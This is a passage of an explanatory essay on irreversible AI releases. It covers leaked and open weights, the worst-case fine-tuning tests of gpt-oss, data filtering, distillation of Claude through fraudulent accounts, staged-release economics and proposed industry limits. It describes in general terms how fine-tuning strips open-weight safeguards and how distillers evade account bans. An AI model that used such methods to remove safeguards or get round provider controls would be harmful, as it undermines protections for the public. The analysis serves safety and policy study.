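In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version and publishing the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after hosted access began, according to Solaiman. Since Stability AI was going to publish the weights anyway, what it mostly lost was time to watch how people used the hosted version and to change its plans if something went wrong.

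In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked about a week later. When many people hold a copy, a leak is likely even if nearly all of them are careful. If each researcher has a 0.5% chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is about 10%. With 1,000 researchers, it is over 99%.

A developer or a website can also try to take back a model that it published deliberately. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, released GPT-4chan, which he had made by fine-tuning the open-weight language model GPT-J on posts from a message board known for hateful and extremist content. Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access to GPT-4chan, but by then people had been able to download it. Someone without a copy could also have tried to make a similar model, because GPT-J and the collection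 of posts were public.

Deleting a model from a website doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded, because they work without the original. An old copy may become easier to use as suitable hardware gets cheaper.

Most models also become less interesting as they age. Hardly anyone would use GPT-2 to write fake news today, because much better models are easy to find. But some dangerous abilities don't go out of date. A model that could help someone produce a known virus would remain dangerous until there were better defences against that virus, however outdated the model had become.

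### Why safeguards in open weights don't last

Many of a hosted model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave these programs out. The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo these too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

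Most people don't have the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can do it and publish the altered version for anyone to download and use. A safeguard that defeats 99 out of 100 attackers therefore gives little protection if the remaining one shares the altered model.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. A tractor maker might fine-tune an open-weight model on its repair manuals to improve its answers to farmers' questions. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data of this kind made models less safe. The company might never notice, because it would probably test the new version only on questions about tractors.

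### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Because attackers can remove a model's safeguards, testing the model as released may reveal little about the version they will eventually have. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

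OpenAI researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused unsafe requests, and found that this did not reduce its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where it could search the web. They compared the resulting models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

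| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
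| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every time | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models, but wouldn't greatly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was right to test the version of gpt-oss an attacker could make rather than the one it planned to release. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it otherwise might have. For example, it compared gpt-oss after extra training with other open-weight models that it had not given comparable training.

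Other testing choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that they connected the model to fairly simple tools. Many of its failures in the hacking tests came from managing its time badly, having trouble with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself. Better software around the model might prevent some of these mistakes. An attacker in 2028 will be able to run the weights released in 2025 with newer software that OpenAI could not test.

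Comparing each release with existing models also has a weakness that grows over time. If the best open-weight model scores 40 on a biology test and each new one scores only 3 points more than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. After ten releases, the best score is 70. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, the standard of comparison never falls. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

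A developer can do such tests while it still controls the weights. In an account that Z.AI helped to write, Tse and colleagues describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3 in steps because of concerns about misuse. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order was sensible because Z.AI could reverse every step before the last.

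### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. They often measure how long a safeguard lasts in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. Developers often report that their safeguards last thousands of steps or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. One common method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, so a little more training can bring it back.

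A more promising method is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter that searched training data for words associated with biological threats. In some versions, a small language model then checked the flagged documents so that the filter removed fewer harmless ones. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents meant for the main part of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data.

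The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the dangerous topics and just as well on unrelated topics. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, equivalent to 3,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added later could resist.

Filtering whole documents is rather crude, because a useful history of agriculture may contain two dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the models good at related subjects such as biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power.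 When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Their filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during training. To bring the one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered model, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

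These results are encouraging, but the models were tiny compared with current frontier models, and most of the tests used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that cut. Halving the data may not be enough, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

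Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer dangerous questions when given the necessary text, for example through a web search. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so filtering may delay an attacker who already has suitable text by only an afternoon. Filtering would be a more serious obstacle if the text were secret or hard to find, but researchers don't yet know how often it is. Filtering is also less suitable as a defence against hacking than against biological weapons, because a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help anyone repair it.

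### What can still help after publication

A developer can ask websites to remove a dangerous model, publish a safer version, and trace altered copies that appear online. Some tracing methods compare the weights of two models to judge whether one came from the other, while others hide an identifying mark in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues discuss both and note that it is difficult to make these marks hard to remove without affecting the model. Tracing may help a website delete copies or a court decide who was responsible, but it doesn't find or remove copies on private computers.

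Society can also become harder to harm. Tse and colleagues suggest stronger computer security, and checks by companies that make DNA to order so that a customer can't easily buy part of a dangerous virus. If an open-weight model is good at finding flaws in the software that runs water pumps, engineers can fix those flaws even though nobody can remove the ability from every copy of the model. These defences work against every model with the same ability, including ones that nobody has traced. But they are slow and expensive, and most of the people paying for them will have had no part in releasing the model.

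### Benefits of weights that nobody can withdraw

The same permanence benefits people who use open-weight models for ordinary purposes. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, its customers lost access on the same day. A company running GLM-5.3 on its own machines doesn't face that risk, and neither does someone who becomes as attached to an open-weight model as some users were to GPT-4o. Both can keep using their model after its developer changes its prices, goes out of business or gets into a dispute with a government.

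Other benefits depend on having the weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need to examine them, and outsiders used DeepSeek's R1 for independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. A clinic can use a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company. People can adapt one to a language that so few customers speak that a large provider might see no profit in supporting it.

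Tse and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. That seems clearly true of most models, which can't do anything very dangerous. The question is much harder for the few that could help someone kill thousands of people. The market for small open-weight models can thrive even if nobody publishes the most dangerous large ones.

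### How companies copy a model through its answers

Someone who never gets hold of a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. A company that wants its model to become better at repairing software could collect 500,000 faulty programs, ask a leading hosted model to repair each one and explain the repair, and train its own model on the answers. The company's model may become much better at this work without anyone writing 500,000 solutions by hand, though it won't become identical to the leading one.

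Developers often distil their own models, which means training smaller, cheaper models on their outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which doesn't seem remarkable for a programmer who uses Claude every day. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because many accounts sent similar requests about the same narrow skills, and it connected them to the companies through IP addresses and other technical records.

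Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers offered access through large networks of accounts. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic later reported much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its figures for at least seven Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. At that rate, a company could have had almost nine million exchanges with Fable 5 in the three days between its launch and its suspension. Even if a model is suspended soon after release, someone may therefore have had time to copy some of its behaviour.

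### How strong the evidence of copying is

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and used its first report to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Outsiders would need Anthropic's account records to check them. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations on 8 September, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China called the claims unfounded and said distillation was common in the industry.

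Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made the same point to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He thought Anthropic wanted to slow China's progress and protect its own position. SenseTime later appeared on Anthropic's list. He is right that the technique is common, and American companies may use Chinese models the same way. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data. But the fact that the technique is common doesn't answer the accusation that companies used thousands of fake accounts to get around Anthropic's rules.

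Anthropic's counts of exchanges are evidence of widespread copying, but they don't measure how much any model improved or how far behind these companies would be without the copying. Some exchanges may have had little to do with training. Anthropic accused Moonshot, for example, of secretly sending Claude about 300,000 questions from Moonshot's own customers over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers would have to compare a model trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

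### What remains after the accounts are closed

When Anthropic closes an account, the account holder keeps the answers the model has already given. A developer can use those answers to train successive models. If the developer publishes the weights of any of them, the copied abilities become as hard to withdraw as those of any other open-weight model.

Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep Anthropic's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who wants Claude's programming skills has little reason to collect examples of it refusing requests. But the developer may add safeguards of its own.

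The commercial advantage of copying probably fades fairly quickly. Open-weight models already catch up within months, and once several companies offer a skill cheaply, it matters little who copied it first. But when an ability is dangerous, defenders need the time before others catch up, so losing even a few months of it to copying could matter.

Most available remedies work only while copying is under way. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts, made it harder to open accounts under false pretences, and shares warning signs with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers avoid such controls by buying records of other people's conversations. The provider sees only a genuine customer's questions and may never learn that the customer sold the answers.

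Strong safeguards can prevent some copying, since nobody can learn from an answer the model doesn't give. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Z.AI first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to an older model. Companies therefore have another reason to restrict a dangerous function from the first day instead of waiting to see whether anyone misuses it.

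### Images that outlast a function

Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI restricted the function, which it could do because it hosts Grok. But the existing images were ordinary picture files, so anyone who had one could still save or share it without using Grok.

Suppose a man makes such a picture of a colleague and posts it on a Monday. The website removes it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the chatbot's provider blocks all similar requests. By then 300 people have seen the picture and 12 have saved it. Two years later one of the 12 posts it again with her name, and it appears when a possible employer searches for her. The provider's restriction has protected other women from the same treatment, but it did not help her because people had already saved the picture.

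An abusive AI-generated picture of a real person can do harm for as long as somebody keeps it and people can recognise the victim. Websites can still limit its spread by calculating a digital fingerprint of a reported image and automatically blocking new uploads that match it. This works less well if someone has altered the image, and not at all in private messages or on websites that don't take part. A provider that keeps a record of its model's images could help by sending websites the fingerprints of all the abusive ones, so that victims don't have to find and report the images themselves.

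Providers of hosted models can also mark images as machine-made when generating them. Tse and colleagues explain that this is unreliable for open-weight models, because users can run them without the marking or train it away. A label would at least make it harder to pass off a fake picture as a photograph, though many victims would find the picture humiliating even if everyone knew it was fake.

Restricting one service may send some users to another tool. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The restriction is still worthwhile, because many people who would type a request into a popular chatbot won't learn to run a model at home. It is most valuable if it is in place before the first images are made.

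### Words and actions

The text a model produces can also have lasting effects. Before Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, Kilcher had used it to post on the 4chan board he had trained it on, without telling other users that a model was writing the posts. Some users agreed with it and others argued heatedly with it. Removing the model could not change what they had read or written in reply.

Some of an agent's actions are easy to undo, but others are impossible to undo. If a shop's agent accidentally changes 4,000 prices overnight, the shop can restore the old ones from a backup. If the agent has also emailed a confidential price list to a competitor, the shop can ask the competitor to delete it but can't make anyone forget it. Likewise, OpenAI couldn't make people forget the method that its long-running model published in a public contest.

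Good records help a great deal with reversible actions, because people need to know what the agent did before they can undo it. For irreversible actions, the provider has to act beforehand, for example by making the agent ask a person before it sends anything outside the company. Asking takes time, and people who have to approve 200 messages a day may stop reading them.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

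If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT in January 2023, every other technology company would still have known how many people wanted to use a chatbot. This knowledge affected companies that had copied nothing from OpenAI.

On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot for the public based on its LaMDA model. Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot the next day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March.

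ChatGPT is more likely to have affected Google's willingness to release a chatbot than its ability to build one, because Google already had LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared. Google had been cautious about offering the public a system that made things up, and ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use one anyway. It also gave Google a reason to fear that people would ask a competitor's chatbot instead of searching on Google.

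Microsoft's case is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence because Microsoft had begun testing chatbots before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may still have made Microsoft launch sooner or more boldly.

Microsoft's preparations also suggest that Bing's chatbot might have reached the public in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Google would then have faced similar pressure from a direct competitor in search. In that case, ChatGPT brought Bard forward by perhaps a few months. The effect could have been larger, because Bing was much less popular than Google and its chatbot's strange behaviour might have persuaded other companies to wait.

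The release of ChatGPT probably also weakened other companies' reasons for restraint. A company that waits to avoid starting a race, as Anthropic did with Claude, has much less reason to keep waiting once another company has started one. One release can therefore lead to several others, even if all the companies would have preferred to wait.

Later events are harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Within a few months, companies were also responding to GPT-4, to Bard and to each other. By 2026, the huge sums they were spending on data centres depended on several generations of better models and on investors who expected large profits. ChatGPT may have helped to start this spending, but too many other things contributed for any estimate of its share to mean much.

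Rivals' expectations can outlast the product that created them, but they are easier to reverse than a leak. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, when competition was much fiercer than in 2022. A company can decide to slow down at any time, and is more likely to if it trusts its competitors to do the same or if a law requires them all to. The weights of Stable Diffusion cannot be recalled this way, because everyone with a copy would have to agree to delete it.

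## How irreversibility changes the choice of when to release

A company can decide whether to release a model by comparing the expected benefits with the expected harms. If the company can't undo the release, that comparison leaves out the value of what it could learn by waiting. It may learn next month that the model is dangerous, and it can act on that only if it hasn't already released the model.

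### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today. Publication benefits society by 10 units if the model is sound and harms it by 60 if the model has a serious flaw, and the developer puts the chance of a flaw at 0.1. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Since this is above zero, a simple comparison with not publishing favours publication.

Now suppose an outside laboratory will finish a test next month that always finds the flaw if there is one. A developer that waits will publish only if the model is sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. That is 6 more than publishing today, minus any loss from the month's delay. Economists call this extra amount option value, because the developer keeps the option of not publishing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land, which people can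 postpone but often can't reverse.

Waiting has no option value if the release is fully reversible or if no new information is coming. A developer that could recall every copy and undo all the harm might as well publish today and withdraw the model if a laboratory testing it found a flaw. If no laboratory were testing the model, a developer that waited a month would lose that month's benefits without learning anything.

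Some information about an AI model comes only from releasing it, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. A developer could wait a year and still not know what users would have found in a week. Staged release lets the developer get some of that information at lower risk.

### Releasing to everyone or to 5% first

The following invented example has two periods of equal length. As before, the chance of a serious flaw is 0.1, and a full release gains 10 per period if the model is sound and loses 60 if it is flawed. The company can release the model to everyone immediately, or give it to 5% of users in the first period and everyone else in the second.

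If the company releases the model to everyone in the first period, it always notices any flaw by the end of that period and withdraws the model. If it first runs a trial on 5% of users, it notices a flaw with probability 0.8. If it misses the flaw, it releases the model to everyone in the second period. Some harm may continue after a withdrawal, so let r be the share of first-period harm that recurs in the second period.

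| | Everyone at once | 5% first |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 |
| Second period, sound model | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Second period, flaw missed by the trial | – | −0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = −1.2 |
| Harm that recurs after withdrawal | −0.1 × 60 × r = −6r | −0.1 × 0.8 × 3 × r = −0.24r |
| Total | 12 − 6r | 7.95 − 0.24r |

If harm stops when the company withdraws the model (r = 0), releasing to everyone is better, at 12 against 7.95. If all the harm recurs (r = 1), the staged release is better, at 7.71 against 6. The two options are equal when 12 − 6r = 7.95 − 0.24r, which gives r = 4.05 ÷ 5.76, or about 0.70.

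Immediate release can be the better choice even when a flawed model does six times as much harm as a sound one does good, because the model is probably sound and staging makes 95% of users wait for it. That delay loses 8.55 in benefits. Staging prevents 5.7 of harm in the first period, but 1.2 of that reduction is lost because the trial can miss the flaw. If the harm doesn't recur, staging therefore loses more in benefits than the 4.5 of harm it prevents.

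A hosted chatbot that gives the wrong shop opening hours has an r close to 0, because people stop going to closed shops soon after the company fixes it. Published weights that help people break into computers have an r close to 1, because the copies work as well after withdrawal as before. Many faults fall in between, and a company often won't know r when it has to decide.

The result also depends heavily on how good the trial is:

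| Chance that the trial reveals a flaw | Value of staged release | Staging is better when r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.15 − 0.30r | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 7.95 − 0.24r | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.15 − 0.15r | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 − 0.015r | Never, if r is at most 1 |

Even a perfect trial isn't worth the delay if less than half of the harm recurs. A trial that misses half of all flaws is never better than immediate release, even when all the harm recurs. A company can't justify staging only on the grounds that the harm is permanent, because if a small release teaches it little, it faces the same risk later.

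The example overstates the value of staging in one respect, because it stops after two periods and leaves out the lasting harm from a flaw that the trial missed. It understates the value in another, because the trial takes a whole period. A company that could learn as much in a quarter of the time would lose much less by waiting. The example also adds up gains and losses without considering who gets them, although the people harmed may never have used the model.

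### Economic models of slow and fast adoption

Economists have studied the same choice for whole economies, and their advice differs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a technology like generative AI slowly. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage they do will grow as the technology improves.

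Society learns by waiting. Let μ be the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there were one. As long as nothing happens, μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back after a disaster. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

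Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. A faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters less to the total value of future output when that output is growing quickly.

The 40-year figure follows largely from the assumption that dangers take decades to appear. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses little by waiting at first. For these reasons, the figure should not be read as a forecast for AI. The more useful lesson for a single release is that caution should increase with the chance of being unable to switch back.

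Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His model also has two periods, and he assumes that society learns about harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so 5% adoption gives a 5% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

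When adoption is reversible, Gans finds that society should adopt AI fully or not at all. Let b be the benefit, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the importance of the second period relative to the first. Full adoption is worth:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The numbers in the release example correspond to b = 10 and d = 70, since a flawed model then loses 60 overall. If both periods count equally, full adoption is worthwhile whenever μ is below 25%. (The threshold printed in his January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this formula requires a plus.) With only one period, the limit would be about 14%. At a 20% chance of harm, society would accept an expected loss of 4 in the first period in order to learn, because it would expect to gain 8 in the second.

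Gans also considers adoption that nobody can reverse. He agrees that caution can be worthwhile in this case, but the limited release he favors still reaches a great many users. With the same numbers and a 10% chance of harm, releasing to a share x of users is worth 3 + 9x − 6x². The best share is 75%, which is worth about 6.4, compared with 6 for releasing to everyone and about 3.4 for releasing to 5%.

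That last figure is low because a 5% release reveals so little in his model. His assumption fits very rare faults better than common ones, because a small trial can reveal common faults almost as well as a large one.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), adds a form of learning between these two. As Gans describes it, they study beta testing that produces evidence without adoption, and compare the value of testing to a developer with its value to society. They don't directly examine how fast adoption should be. But if society gains more from a test than the developer does, the developer will tend to test too little, which is a reason to make trials compulsory.

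The disagreement over whether to adopt quickly or slowly is mostly about how society learns of a technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that learning does not depend on adoption, but they accept that early use might help society learn and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Gans assumes that learning comes from use, and would probably recommend delay too if laboratories could find the harms by themselves. Both assumptions are partly true for AI companies, because replaying old conversations can reveal some faults before release, but others appear only in use.

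The balance can also change over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, waiting is more valuable now because laboratories can use the time to study these models.

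### When any one developer can release

The discussion so far has assumed that a single decision-maker chooses when to release. In practice, several companies may be able to build the same dangerous model, and it takes only one of them to release it. Suppose five companies could each publish a model that would do more harm than good. Each studies the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten companies, it would be about 65%.

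Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when nobody is reckless or greedy, because the company that most overestimates the value of release decides for everybody. The more companies there are, the larger that mistake is likely to be. The others may be able to persuade the company to withdraw the model if it has only offered hosted access, but they can't reverse the release once it has published the weights.

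The 41% chance that at least one company publishes assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading test, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance falls towards 10%. Competition can raise the chance, because a company that sees a rival preparing to publish may lower its own standards.

A developer can allow for the curse by asking why others with the same ability haven't released anything similar. They may be slower, but they may also have found a good reason to wait. A voting rule would help more. If at least three of the five companies had to agree to publication, and each had an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than 1%. But companies could also block a useful model, possibly because it competed with their own. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break competition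 law, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

### If a rival will release anyway

Companies often defend a release by saying that a competitor would soon have done the same. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, the public will face the danger whatever the first company does. The company that waits loses customers and income, and perhaps its influence over how the industry behaves. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that it also loses investors and the best researchers. She concludes that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer.

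A short delay can reduce harm if people use it to prepare, even when a rival then releases a similar model. Suppose a model can work out how to open an electronic lock used by 10,000 shops, and the manufacturer knows about the weakness and can replace 500 locks a week. If one company holds its model back for six weeks before a rival releases one with the same ability, burglars will be able to break into 3,000 fewer shops.

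This reply works only if someone knows what to prepare for and has the means to do it. If the manufacturer hasn't heard about the problem, or can't make new locks for a year, the six weeks achieve almost nothing. A company that delays a release to protect the public therefore has a strong reason to tell the people who can use the time what to prepare for.

The claim that a rival will release anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies would each earn 8 if both waited until their models were safer. If only one releases early, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. If both release early, each earns 5. Whatever the other does, a company earns more by releasing early, so both do, and each earns 5 instead of 8. Each can then truthfully say that the other would have released anyway. Both could earn more by agreeing to wait, provided each could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

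Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states such as China to build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection weaker than it sounds. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei has reasons for continuing that are unrelated to China. If he would support such a pause, he needs a treaty and a way to verify it.

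### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds tie protections to dangerous abilities in advance, which makes them examples of what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon the ability will appear. But when each company writes its own conditions, the company with the least demanding ones can still expose everyone to the danger.

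In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a common measurement based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text it has kept out of the training data.

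The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

An OpenAI scientist proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would specify in advance what they had to achieve before going further, and later set new limits beyond the first. Sam Altman supported the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

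A limit on general ability would preserve option value in a way that tests for known dangers can't. A company can test a model for hacking skills because it knows about hacking. The limit would make the company stop before a model develops an ability that nobody has thought of, while the company can still choose when to release.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit, however, and Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki listed several himself. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.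 The limit would therefore have to depend heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements."

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies:

| Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A review whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release |
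| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power for regulators to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access like an employee's |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors |
| Pacing | No training or release beyond certain levels of ability without matching progress in safety |

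During the 60-to-90-day wait, a company could still use the new model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei would also let such an agency set the ability levels, for which he suggested no figures. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which he admits is far shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

Both proposals would take effect well before public release. That makes sense if a model can do lasting harm inside the company, or help build a more dangerous one before anyone understands it. Amodei's wait has an initial length that companies can plan around, but it could end before evaluators have learned anything important unless the agency extends it. Pachocki's limit would instead last until researchers reach a milestone, which might take years. Companies under commercial pressure would have a strong incentive to declare that they had reached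 it, so someone independent should decide whether they have.

Amodei's law would deal with the unilateralist's curse better than voluntary standards would, because it would bind American companies that disagree with it. According to Diario TI, he argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Voluntary standards could start sooner than a law, but the company most likely to make a dangerous mistake may not sign them.

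Some also doubt how firmly Anthropic supports its own proposal. Diario TI quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. It also mentions an Anthropic draft bill, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law. Other critics want much more than Anthropic proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar told followers that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

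Some people also object that the limits would sacrifice too many benefits. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. But it warns that fear of AI self-improvement could lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in research, and hold back biomedicine and economic growth. This is the loss from waiting in the two-period example on a much larger scale, and it is irreversible for people who die before a delayed cure arrives.

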